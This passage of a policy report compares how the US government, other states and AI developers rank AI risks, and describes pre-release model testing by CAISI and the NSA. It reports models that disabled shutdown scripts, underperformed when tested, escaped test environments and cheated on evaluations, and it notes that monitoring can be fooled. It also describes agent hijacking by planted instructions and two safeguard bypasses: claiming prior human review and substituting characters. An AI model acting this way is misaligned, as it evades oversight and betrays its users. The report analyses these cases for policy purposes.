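Assurance depends on four properties: reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. A hypothetical system that identifies enemy vehicles in drone video can illustrate each one.

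| Property | Definition in NSPM-11 | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performing as required, without failure, under given conditions | Finding vehicles in the kind of desert for which the army bought it | What happens in snow, and whether the army asked for the right thing |
| Robustness | Maintaining "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Snow, smoke and camouflage | How high the level must be |
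| Steerability | Being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues given objectives | Making it look for missile launchers instead of tanks | Whether the objective is lawful or wise |
| Controllability | Being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and correct them as needed | Noticing that it marks buses as tanks, and stopping it | How fast the correction must come, and who makes it |

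Steerability is a demanding standard because, a year earlier, the White House had described the inner workings of these systems as poorly understood. Controllability comes closest to the developers' concern about loss of control, but it depends on monitoring, which a deceptive model might fool just as it might fool a test.

All four properties describe how well an AI system serves the people operating it. A model that gave a terrorist correct instructions for making a nerve agent would be reliable and steerable from the terrorist's point of view. The definitions therefore do not limit misuse by the public, so developers need other safeguards against it. NSM-25 had defined "AI safety" to include malicious use, accidents and unintended behaviour. NSPM-11 drops that term and defines only "AI security", the protection of AI systems.

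Two former officials, Nguyen and Horowitz, assessed the memorandum for the Council on Foreign Relations in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, explains that in practice the standard means agencies should secure a system, test it before use, monitor it while it runs, and be able to cut it off as soon as it goes wrong.

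### What the intelligence agencies say

The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment is the best public guide to what their analysts think, though it does not set policy. The March 2026 edition covers AI in a chapter on technology, alongside quantum computing (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026). AI is not among the top concerns listed for the American homeland, which include organised crime, drugs, migration, terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction.

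The section on AI is about a page long and mostly concerns competition. It calls China the most capable competitor, says China aims to displace the United States as the world's AI leader by 2030, and warns that other powers' progress threatens American advantages. It also says that armed forces have used AI in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and that AI could help design weapons and conduct cyber operations.

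The assessment briefly mentions loss of control twice. The agencies consider it "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines", and they want careful engineering to reduce the risks of autonomy before AI is in wide use. They do not describe how control might fail or how likely that is. One reason may be that the assessment concentrates on threats during the next year.

Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compared three years of US intelligence assessments and found that AI was far more prominent in 2026. But the latest edition did not meaningfully discuss AI-made disinformation or election interference, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. Defense One notes that the administration had since been dismantling efforts against misinformation, while allied governments still treated it as a threat. The omission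 is therefore weak evidence that the danger has shrunk.

### Five kinds of risk

Five worries recur in the policy documents: that enemies might use AI against the United States, that they might steal it from American developers, that it might fail when the government uses it, that a supplier might switch it off, and that the United States might fall behind its rivals.

| Risk | NSM-25 (2024) | AI Action Plan (2025) | Order 14409 (2026) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
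|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemies use AI | Tests for weapons, cyberattack and autonomy, with deadlines | Tests recommended, no deadlines | Cyber only, within 30 to 60 days | Intelligence on foreign AI, no deadline |
| Enemies steal AI | Study of weak points within 180 days | Cooperation with developers recommended | Stated as an aim | Partnerships with willing companies within 120 days |
| AI fails in use | Banned uses and minimum practices | Research recommended | Not covered | Policy within 90 days, test methods within 120 |
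| Suppliers switch it off | Only a call for more competition among suppliers | Priority access to computing in an emergency recommended | Not covered | Forbidden, with loss of contracts as the penalty |
| Falling behind rivals | Named as a danger, with advice on faster purchasing within 210 days | The main theme | Part of the stated purpose | New purchasing rules within 120 days |

By the four signs, cyberattack and dependence on suppliers had risen furthest by June 2026. Cyberattack had the shortest deadlines, and dependence on suppliers had a penalty attached. Theft ranked lower because the government could offer help only to companies that wanted it. Biological weapons had fallen the most in the public documents, although they remained one of the main reasons developers restrict their models.

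The concern that a supplier could disable a military AI system is new, and developers would hardly consider it a risk of AI. NSPM-11 groups "commercial entity or adversary" as parties that must not be able to do this. This makes sense to a commander, because a targeting system that stops mid-battle is useless whoever stopped it. But for developers, the ability to change or withdraw a model is one of their main safeguards. Under the memorandum, if Anthropic or OpenAI discovered that a model in military use was behaving dangerously, the company would need government approval before materially changing it.

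### Why slow adoption counts as a risk

Delay in adopting AI can be a security risk for a military because military power is relative, whereas a company that delays a product loses money but would not normally be said to face a safety risk. If a rival's analysts can search satellite images in minutes while American analysts take hours, the rival may find its targets first, even if American equipment works as well as it did the year before. Under the homeland security formula, the country has become more vulnerable, even without a new enemy or a new weakness in its own systems.

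In NSPM-11, the administration is particularly concerned about the gap between the AI "available to the public" and the AI that national security staff can use. If approving a new model for secret networks took a year, an intelligence officer would be working with a year-old model while the hackers she was tracking subscribed to the current one. The White House had already argued in the Action Plan that slow adoption was holding back the benefits of AI more than any shortage of good models. It recommended regularly comparing AI use in the American armed forces and intelligence agencies with AI use in those of rivals.

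Biden had already raised this concern in NSM-25, warning that the government "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it failed to use AI with responsible speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes Trump's NSPM-11 as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. Nguyen disagrees, and thinks the memorandum requires both speed and safeguards. The deadlines give some support to the journal's reading, because agencies could start buying faster before they had agreed how to test what they bought. The revised purchasing rules and the standard test methods were due on the same October date, but the test methods still had to go through White House review before publication.

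Treating delay as a risk can justify skipping almost any check, since every check takes time and a rival might not bother with it. But the Action Plan attributes slow adoption partly to distrust of the technology and a lack of clear standards for managing its risks. If that is right, good testing would also help agencies adopt AI faster, because officers would have better reasons to rely on it.

### More caution or fewer guardrails

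Observers disagreed about the direction of the June directives. Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for limits on weapons, reads both as a move toward caution. He cites the reviews of models before release, the testing that NSPM-11 requires, and that directive's ban on unlawful surveillance. He attributes the change partly to evidence of rogue behaviour, in which advanced models got around restrictions people had imposed on them.

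The civil liberties group EPIC took the opposite view four days after Trump signed NSPM-11. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum tells agencies to respect constitutional rights without explaining how. NSPM-11 has no equivalent of the framework that accompanied NSM-25. EPIC also objects that the memorandum refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although constitutional protections apply to noncitizens in the United States too.

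Klare and EPIC disagree largely because Klare compares the June directives with Trump's own 2025 policy, while EPIC compares NSPM-11 with Biden's memorandum. The government became more cautious about the models that developers release, at least where hacking is concerned, but it also removed detailed limits on its own use of AI. Klare's case is weaker on the government's own use, because NSM-25 already required testing, and a ban on "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance forbids only what other rules already forbid.

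EPIC's case depends partly on what replaces the old framework. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy on AI use in national security systems, and that policy should match the rules for civilian agencies as far as appropriate. It could restore some of the lost protections, though agencies would no longer have to start from a published list of forbidden uses.

Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity than change, because the emphasis on human responsibility has long had support in both parties and an update to the rules on autonomous weapons was already expected. He questions whether an administration that resists limits on its own power will enforce the limits it has written. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) is more critical of past policy, saying that NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

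Nguyen thinks NSPM-11 leaves open whether the company, the president's lawyers, the courts or Congress decides which uses are lawful. He wants Congress to put the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, the revised weapons rules and the testing requirements into law. Without a statute, they last only as long as a president wants them to, and Biden's detailed limits lasted less than twenty months.

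## Where the two rankings differ, and why

By June 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the US government had each set a formal threshold for hacking ability, but they agreed on little else. Developers also have thresholds for biological weapons and for AI that can automate research, neither of which Trump's June directives mention. The directives do penalise suppliers that disable a model in government use, which no developer counts as a danger of AI. Comparing the US with Britain, the European Union and China could show whether the US is unusual or whether governments in general see AI risk differently from companies.

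UK AISI does not make policy, so readers have to infer its priorities from what it studies. When the British government renamed it in February 2025, ministers told it to concentrate on dangers with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack, fraud and child sexual abuse, and to drop bias and freedom of speech. The institute continued to research loss of control, including by testing whether models have the skills to copy themselves to other computers.

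The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess "systemic risks". Signing the code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is one way to comply. Every signatory must assess four risks: CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattack, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Signatories decide in advance how much of each risk they will accept, and may not release a model that exceeds those limits. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the Act.

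China's list comes from TC260, a standards committee under the country's internet regulator. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third version in three years, sorts risks into those in the technology itself, those that come from using it, and wider effects on society. Wen Yuheng, a Chinese legal scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark.

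In the table, "trigger" means that a defined finding sets off a defined response, and "named" means that the document or body addresses the risk without such a rule. The American column covers the 2025 Action Plan and the two June 2026 directives.

| Risk | Developers' frameworks | US directives | UK AISI | EU code | China's framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Trigger; nuclear at Google DeepMind only | Named in 2025, absent in June 2026 | Named, chiefly chemical and biological | Trigger | Named in the 2025 version |
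| Cyberattack | Trigger at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Trigger | Named | Trigger | Named |
| Loss of control, including self-improving AI | Trigger, mainly for automated research | Named only for the government's own systems | Named | Trigger | Named, and a governing principle |
| Manipulation of people | Trigger at Google DeepMind only | Absent | Named | Trigger | Named |
| Errors and bias in ordinary use | Absent | Named for the government's own systems | Bias excluded since 2025 | Mostly left to the rest of the AI Act | Named |
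| A supplier or foreign state cutting off AI | Absent | Trigger | Absent | Absent | Named |
| Falling behind rivals | Absent | Named | Absent | Absent | Named only for cyber defence |

### Washington as the exception

On loss of control, the other three governments are closer to the developers than to the United States. The American directives address it only in systems that the government operates, which officers must be able to monitor and correct. The EU code covers any sufficiently capable model on the European market, whoever uses it.

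China has moved in the same direction. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) notes that TC260 added "prevent loss of control" as a governance principle in its 2025 version. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that this version also covered catastrophic risks and the dangers of open-source models in more depth. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, quoted by China Daily, called the change a "major leap" because the aim had shifted from preventing particular risks to keeping the technology under human control.

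The 2026 version is more concrete. TC260 describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that deliberately performed badly once they noticed they were being tested, and models that broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement, and that this may outpace people's ability to foresee and direct it.

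The same document calls promoting innovation the "first priority" of AI governance. A government can therefore want to win the AI race and still list loss of control as a risk, so the race alone does not explain why U.S. directives omit that risk.

Naming a risk is weak evidence of how highly it ranks, as the American documents showed, and the Chinese framework names dozens, from hallucinated answers to accidents with household robots. The comparison is also uneven. Washington's June directives instruct security agencies and soldiers, while the foreign documents come from a research institute, a civilian regulator and a standards committee. China's armed forces may rank risks much as the Pentagon does. The United States itself had tests for autonomous behaviour on its list until Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026.

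The last two rows of the table look more like a real divide between states and companies. American officials fear that a company or an adversary could disable AI that the armed forces depend on. TC260 similarly warns that "individual countries", meaning the United States, are using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off supplies of chips, software and services. Neither fear appears in a developer's framework. The blanks for Britain and the EU are weaker evidence, because UK AISI does not buy weapons and the AI Act exempts systems built solely for military or national security use.

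### Four explanations

Legal duty explains the bottom of the table well, but not the rest. A defence ministry must be ready to fight at short notice, and a developer has no such duty. If duty determined the whole list, developers would name only the dangers that the law or their customers required them to name. But by February 2026 Anthropic had kept a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks for more than two years, and no law required Anthropic or TC260 to start with loss of control.

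Secret intelligence could explain why Washington puts hacking first, since agencies may know of planned attacks that they cannot make public. It explains less well why the directives leave out loss of control and biological weapons. Britain shares intelligence with the United States more closely than almost any other country, and its institute still studies loss of control. The American agencies' own threat assessment still listed weapons of mass destruction among the main dangers to the homeland. NSPM-11 has a classified annex, so outsiders cannot be sure, but little public evidence suggests that secret intelligence led officials to consider biological weapons less dangerous.

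Developers are often suspected of putting commercial interests first, which would explain their silence on everyday harms. Strict rules against fraud or bad advice would affect millions of paying customers, whereas a filter for questions about nerve agents inconveniences relatively few. Commercial interest is harder to reconcile with a company publicising its own product's misalignment, as Anthropic does over more than 60 pages of its August 2026 risk report. A cynical explanation is that such warnings advertise how powerful the product is. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings from Anthropic's researchers also attracted attention in China. But Chinese policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks, and TC260 had adopted its principle a year earlier.

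Governments have commercial interests too. CAISI is supposed to promote the industry it tests, and the Action Plan was largely a programme for selling American AI abroad. These interests may explain some of the US government's reluctance to regulate, but they do not explain why it made an exception for hacking, the ability that was then attracting the most attention to American developers from customers who wanted to defend their software.

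The remaining explanation is that assessors act on what they can measure. A test of hacking ability gives a fairly clear result because the attack either succeeds or fails, and assessors can check the tests against real attacks. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written mainly by researchers in Beijing with contributors from Chinese companies and several foreign institutions, compares the evidence for five areas of risk. It finds strong evidence of AI-assisted cyberattacks and fraud, including many incidents and rapid growth. For catastrophic risks, including loss of control, the evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert opinion.

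The report also cites the OECD's count of AI incidents and hazards in the news, which rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to about 4,600 in 2025 and passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. The count partly reflects how much journalists write about AI. Still, an official who wants to justify a new rule can cite thousands of cases of ordinary misuse but only a few of models escaping control.

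Tests for loss of control are less conclusive. Anthropic acknowledges in its own assessment that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and that dangerous abilities might change suddenly as models grow. METR saw a great deal of confidential data but still could not say for certain whether the models had crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. An official would find it hard to base a 60-day deadline on such uncertain results.

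Measurability fits the table best, because it explains why hacking is the only danger on the developers' lists for which the US government set a trigger. It also fits OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion. Yet Anthropic set a threshold for automated research although it struggled to define one, and the EU required signatories to assess manipulation although nobody measures it well. The US government gave risks less weight when the evidence was poor and the EU did not, so the assessors must also differ in how they treat poor evidence.

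### The same estimates in opposite orders

An invented example shows how much that choice can matter. Two assessors are ranking a major AI-assisted cyberattack and a loss-of-control disaster. They agree that the cyberattack has a 30 per cent chance of happening, would come a year from now and would cost $10 billion. They also agree that the disaster has a 1 per cent chance, would come ten years from now and would cost $1 trillion.

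The first assessor multiplies probability by harm. The cyberattack has an expected cost of 0.30 × $10 billion = $3 billion, and loss of control has an expected cost of 0.01 × $1,000 billion = $10 billion, so she ranks loss of control first.

The second assessor discounts future losses by 5 per cent a year, as a government might when comparing investments. He then gives full weight to the cyberattack estimate, which is based on past attacks, but only a quarter weight to the other estimate, which is based on laboratory tests and opinion.

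| | Cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost, undiscounted | $3.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| After discounting for time | $3.0 billion ÷ 1.05 = $2.9 billion | $10.0 billion ÷ 1.05¹⁰ = $6.1 billion |
| After weighting for evidence | $2.9 billion × 1 = $2.9 billion | $6.1 billion × 0.25 = $1.5 billion |

He ranks the cyberattack first, by nearly two to one. The discount for time is too small to reverse the order by itself; it would have to exceed 14 per cent a year. The weight for evidence accounts for most of the reversal, and any weight below about 0.47 gives the same order. If the two assessors published only their rankings, readers would probably assume that they disagreed about the danger.

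If the 1 per cent already reflects everything the assessors know and do not know, the second assessor's discount for poor evidence counts the uncertainty twice. He could reply that invented threats compete for funding. Arnold and Mauroni (2026) complain in *Possible Is Not Plausible*, an article in the national security publication War on the Rocks, that discussion of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has become "fantastical" and that nightmare scenarios hijack policy. A planner who has seen money go to the most frightening scenarios has some reason to discount estimates that nobody can check.

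Evidence for this kind of disaster may come too late to help. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argues that waiting and seeing is inadequate for many AI risks because effective countermeasures take time to build. The World Internet Conference report likewise recommends tests and capability thresholds before release where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, even though the evidence is thinner. Where harm is frequent but local, it recommends a rapid response. On that approach, the second assessor may discount loss of control when he divides up this year's budget, but not when he decides which safeguards a model needs before anybody uses it.

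Developers might also rank loss of control higher because they can do more about it. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that the risk of people losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developer trains it and how well the developer can see what it is doing. If he is right, the 1 per cent in the example depends partly on the developer. A security agency can do little about how a company trains its models, but it can help a hospital repair its software. Each may sensibly work hardest on the risk it can reduce most, so their priorities will differ even if neither has discounted anything.

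### Whether developers' thresholds are strict enough

This leaves open how much risk anyone should accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI developers have made that decision themselves and set a far lower safety standard than engineers use for weapons and nuclear plants. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry's power.

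Khlaaf and Myers West take as their model Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found the mathematical analysis of risk. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of one death a year per 10,000 people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life, and a design target of one per 100 million. He thought experts in a democracy should estimate the risk and leave the public's representatives to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West stress that he held to this during a nuclear arms race, and they reject the AI race with China as a reason to lower standards.

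Engineers turn such limits into requirements for particular equipment. A common scale, the safety integrity level, grades a protective device by how often it fails when needed. An emergency valve in a gas plant may fail up to one time in ten at level 1, but at most once in 10,000 at level 4. The engineer then has to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the valve meets the required level in that plant.

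Khlaaf and Myers West find nothing equivalent in developers' frameworks. Developers promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" but give no probability and do not define catastrophe. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse Google DeepMind of misusing the term "safety case" for a process that helps set the target. A safety case is meant to show that a system meets a target already set. They also object to testing models in general rather than for a specific use. Aviation regulators certify a particular design for a particular use, and a commander could not learn from a model's high score on puzzles how often it will misidentify a target.

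Monitors detected misbehaviour in fewer than 0.01 per cent of the Mythos 5.1 responses they checked. This rate includes only the misbehaviour they noticed, and most of the requests were harmless, so it is a different kind of measurement from level 4, though the two are easily confused. A comparable figure would be how often the safeguards fail when the model or a user is trying to defeat them.

They also criticise two government bodies, UK AISI and Task Force Lima, a Pentagon group set up to assess generative AI, for adopting the developers' capability evaluations. They argue that states and companies have become too alike, which is dangerous because officials who see familiar terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" may approve a military system that has only "a veneer of safety".

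The best reply is that the older standards were designed for parts such as valves, which have one job, work in known conditions and fail at a fairly steady rate. An AI model may try to get around its tests, and people deliberately search for prompts that defeat its safeguards. One published jailbreak could make last month's failure rate meaningless, so a figure like one in 10,000 would be falsely precise. A capability threshold also has a more modest purpose, which is to help a developer decide when a general model needs stronger protection. An army that builds a targeting system on the model can still test that system to military standards.

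Events have also weakened part of the case. In April 2025, Khlaaf and Myers West dismissed as speculative the idea that models could act autonomously against people's wishes. The World Internet Conference report now cites incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which models under test reached real outside systems, though at Anthropic the cause was a badly configured test environment.

The reply is strong for models that the public uses and much weaker for military ones. The army knows what a targeting system is for and could set a limit on how often it may mistake a bus for a tank. NSPM-11 sets no such limit, so the US government has not applied the old standard either. The reply also does not address who decides how much danger other people should bear. Difficulty in measuring a risk is a reason to be modest about the estimate, but it gives a company no special right to make that decision.

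### The case for a lead agency

CNAS instead starts from the complaint that nobody in the US government is responsible for seeing AI risk as a whole. Technical expertise is concentrated in a few companies, which lack the security knowledge and the commercial incentive to manage risks to the nation. Voluntary information sharing by these companies is already difficult, and CNAS expects it to get harder as they have more to lose from being open.

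The think tank CNAS mainly proposes making CAISI the lead agency on AI risks across the government and funding it properly. A working group led by the White House science office and the National Security Council would coordinate policy, plan for emergencies and report regularly to Congress. CNAS also wants legal protection for whistleblowers in AI companies, joint exercises with developers, and a review after each serious incident. It would keep testing voluntary for now, but have officials prepare a plan for compulsory testing and information sharing in case companies stop cooperating.

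CNAS presents this as a way to protect the industry as well as the public. It points to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which set nuclear power back by decades, and argues that an AI disaster could provoke a similar reaction. A government that understood the risks could write narrow rules and would be less likely to panic than one taken by surprise.

A lead agency would help with the problem in the table. The NSA assesses hacking risks and the Energy Department's laboratories assess nuclear risks, but no public rule requires any official to compare either with loss of control. A single lead would have to rank all three and could be asked to explain the discounts behind its ranking. But CAISI would be an awkward choice, because it also has to promote the industry and has no authority over the NSA or the Pentagon. Naming it the lead without giving it that authority might add another office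 to consult.

The administration's June 2026 order instead took the lead away from the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, and the Director of National Intelligence now heads the federal task force that Trump set up in October. The United States may get the central coordination that CNAS wanted, but under an intelligence chief. Intelligence agencies are trained to look first for an adversary, and loss of control may not involve one.

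## How governments test models before release

No federal law requires American developers to let the government test a model before release, so CAISI relies on agreements with individual companies. Under these agreements, it has tested models for several kinds of danger and published some of its findings. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second testing process, led by the NSA, that covers only hacking. The government has kept this process almost entirely secret.

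### A CAISI test, step by step

The first testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. CAISI later renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These new agreements let CAISI test models before and after release and do related research. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called the renegotiated documents "updated MOUs". Memoranda of understanding are usually not legally binding, so a developer that pulled out would probably face no legal penalty.

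The developer then gives CAISI access to the model, frequently in a version with reduced or removed safeguards. Testers want this version because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Suppose a model can complete 30 out of 100 hacking tasks, but its safeguards block all but 2 of those 30. Testers who had only the public version would record a score of 2, and could not tell a weak model from a strong one with good safeguards. Someone who later found a jailbreak or stole the model might be able to use it for the other 28 tasks. Testers also need the public version, to find out how hard it is to get around the safeguards.

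CAISI's staff run the tests, and specialists from other agencies can join them. The agreements allow testing in classified environments, so a weapons expert can ask a model classified questions. Some of the work is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to defeat the safeguards.

A low score does not prove that a model is harmless, because testers with more time or better tools might have got a higher one. Scores can also be too high if a model cheats. NIST lists an article on cheating in evaluations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) among CAISI's research. For example, an agent told to break into a practice system might copy a solution published online. Its success would be little evidence of its ability to attack a system with no published solution.

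CAISI tells the developer about the weaknesses it finds. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) gives an example from CAISI's earlier work with Anthropic. Testers got past the safeguards by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. CAISI could not have ordered these fixes, and the agreements aim only at "voluntary product improvements".

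Companies also have their own reasons to take part. Ronald Lewis of the software security firm Black Duck told SecureWorld that participation signals responsibility and stimulates demand in a security market driven by fear and uncertainty.

In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, but most later tests of American models have no public report. According to NIST, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not say how many took place before release, or how many led a developer to change or delay a model. Those figures would be a better measure of CAISI's influence than the total.

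### A published evaluation: DeepSeek

CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. It can test many of them without an agreement because their developers let anyone download the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. It compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models were R1, R1-0528 (an update of R1) and V3.1. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it built privately with universities and other agencies.

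| What CAISI measured | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Ability | The best American model beat DeepSeek's best on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks |
| Cost | One American model cost 35 per cent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance |
| Jailbreaks | With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models |
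| Hijacking | Agents using R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those using American frontier models to follow malicious instructions |
| Political content | DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives |

Hijacking means planting instructions where an agent will read them, such as in an email, so that it abandons its user's task and does what the attacker wants. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away login details. A buyer cannot tell from the 12 to 1 ratio alone how often hijacking succeeds. The ratio could describe failure rates of 12 and 1 per cent, or of 60 and 5 per cent. For some uses, a bank might accept a model that fails 12 per cent of the time but not one that fails 60 per cent of the time.

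The jailbreak results partly reflect how companies distribute their models. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add filters, whereas a downloaded model has only the refusals its developer trained into it. Anyone with the weights can also remove those refusals by training the model further. The fairest American comparison is gpt-oss, because its weights are also public, but a single figure for all the American models doesn't show how gpt-oss performed.

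A comparison based on the price of each request may not apply to a company that runs DeepSeek's models on its own computers, because that company pays for hardware and electricity instead. The political test has a different problem, because a government agency had to decide which statements about a rival government were misleading. CAISI is also supposed to promote American AI, so readers have a reason to check its finding that American models are better on ability, cost and security.

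Other researchers can check some of CAISI's results because it named its comparison models and described its tests. They can also download the DeepSeek models and repeat the public benchmarks. CAISI followed up with an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May 2026, about a month before Trump's order changed who led the government's testing.

### The NSA's route

Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported in May that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director was discussing a framework that would have the Pentagon lead safety tests for AI used by federal, state and local government. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had prompted the discussions. The June order set out a narrower approach centred on the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department.

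If the NSA's director designates a model as covered based on its results on classified hacking benchmarks, the government asks the developer for up to 30 days' access before anyone else outside the company gets it.

Trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together, receive the model next. They are meant to include companies that run critical infrastructure. A power company, for example, could use the model to find and fix flaws in its own software before general release, when attackers could use the same model to look for them.

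An earlier draft of the order reportedly gave the government 90 days for its review. More time would help defenders but hurt companies that release models quickly. Anthropic took about ten weeks to move from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2, so it could have had the successor ready before a 90-day review of the first model ended.

| | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads | CAISI | NSA, with the Treasury and CISA |
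| Dangers tested | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, and others | Hacking only |
| Tests | Mostly unclassified | Classified |
| Threshold | None announced | Classified |
| What the developer learns | Weaknesses that CAISI finds | Whatever the NSA's director decides to share |
| What the public learns | Some reports, mainly on Chinese models | No results so far |

Both routes cover hacking, and a developer might have to take the same model through both. Some officials complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

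### The halt to CAISI's reports

The Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed the order, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government put the order into effect. One of those officials was Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to the summary in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Journal's unnamed sources said the decision came amid growing concern that people could misuse models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. They expected CAISI to keep testing models internally and working with other agencies.

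In a letter of 26 June, Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's new role but asked Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much as possible (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that CAISI's findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI uses its reports on DeepSeek to warn American businesses away from insecure Chinese models. The second argument is hard for the administration to dismiss because its own Action Plan had recommended examining Chinese models.

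Later reporting supports the Journal's account. In November the Associated Press found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that members of Congress had been asking why since August, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). By then at least the main stated reason for the pause no longer applied, because the White House had finished its testing framework at the start of August.

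But the halt was not complete. NIST's website lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's story. The restriction may apply mainly to American models, or officials may have made an exception. Either way, Budd's first concern would remain, because researchers learn little about the strongest models from reports on weaker ones.

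CAISI was in a poor position to resist. It has no permanent legal standing, and it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days, having raised concerns about his ties to Anthropic, his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In May the Commerce Department removed the section about the three newest testing agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

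Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more money and influence. More money and influence would do little for the public unless the reports resumed.

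### The unpublished framework

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the framework for the NSA's route on time (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It would not say what the document contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but the White House did not publish it. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Stan (2026) wrote in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that developers of open-source models were largely left out.

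Officials may have chosen those three companies simply because they were among the most likely to build a covered model. But the rules could matter even more to a developer that publishes its models' weights. It cannot easily give a model to a few trusted partners first and withdraw it if something goes wrong, because downloaded copies stay available. It needs to know early in its planning whether the government will expect a delay.

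The companies taking part are also unknown. DiMolfetta reported that the NSA's deputy director did not name them when calling for access to "all" models in August. Such broad access makes some sense, because the NSA cannot tell whether a model is above its threshold without testing it. It would also give the agency access to many more models than the few that turn out to be covered.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework. Hale (2026), in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, covered the case on 3 September, and a coalition from the left and right soon called for the framework's publication too. The government responded quickly to the lawsuit with 132 pages of records, but blacked out almost everything of interest. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has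 been partly revealed*, learned little from the records except that Kratsios and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

The two sides reached an agreement later in September. In a letter from Cairncross's office, the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed some basic points as unsettled, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments.

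### The dispute over British access

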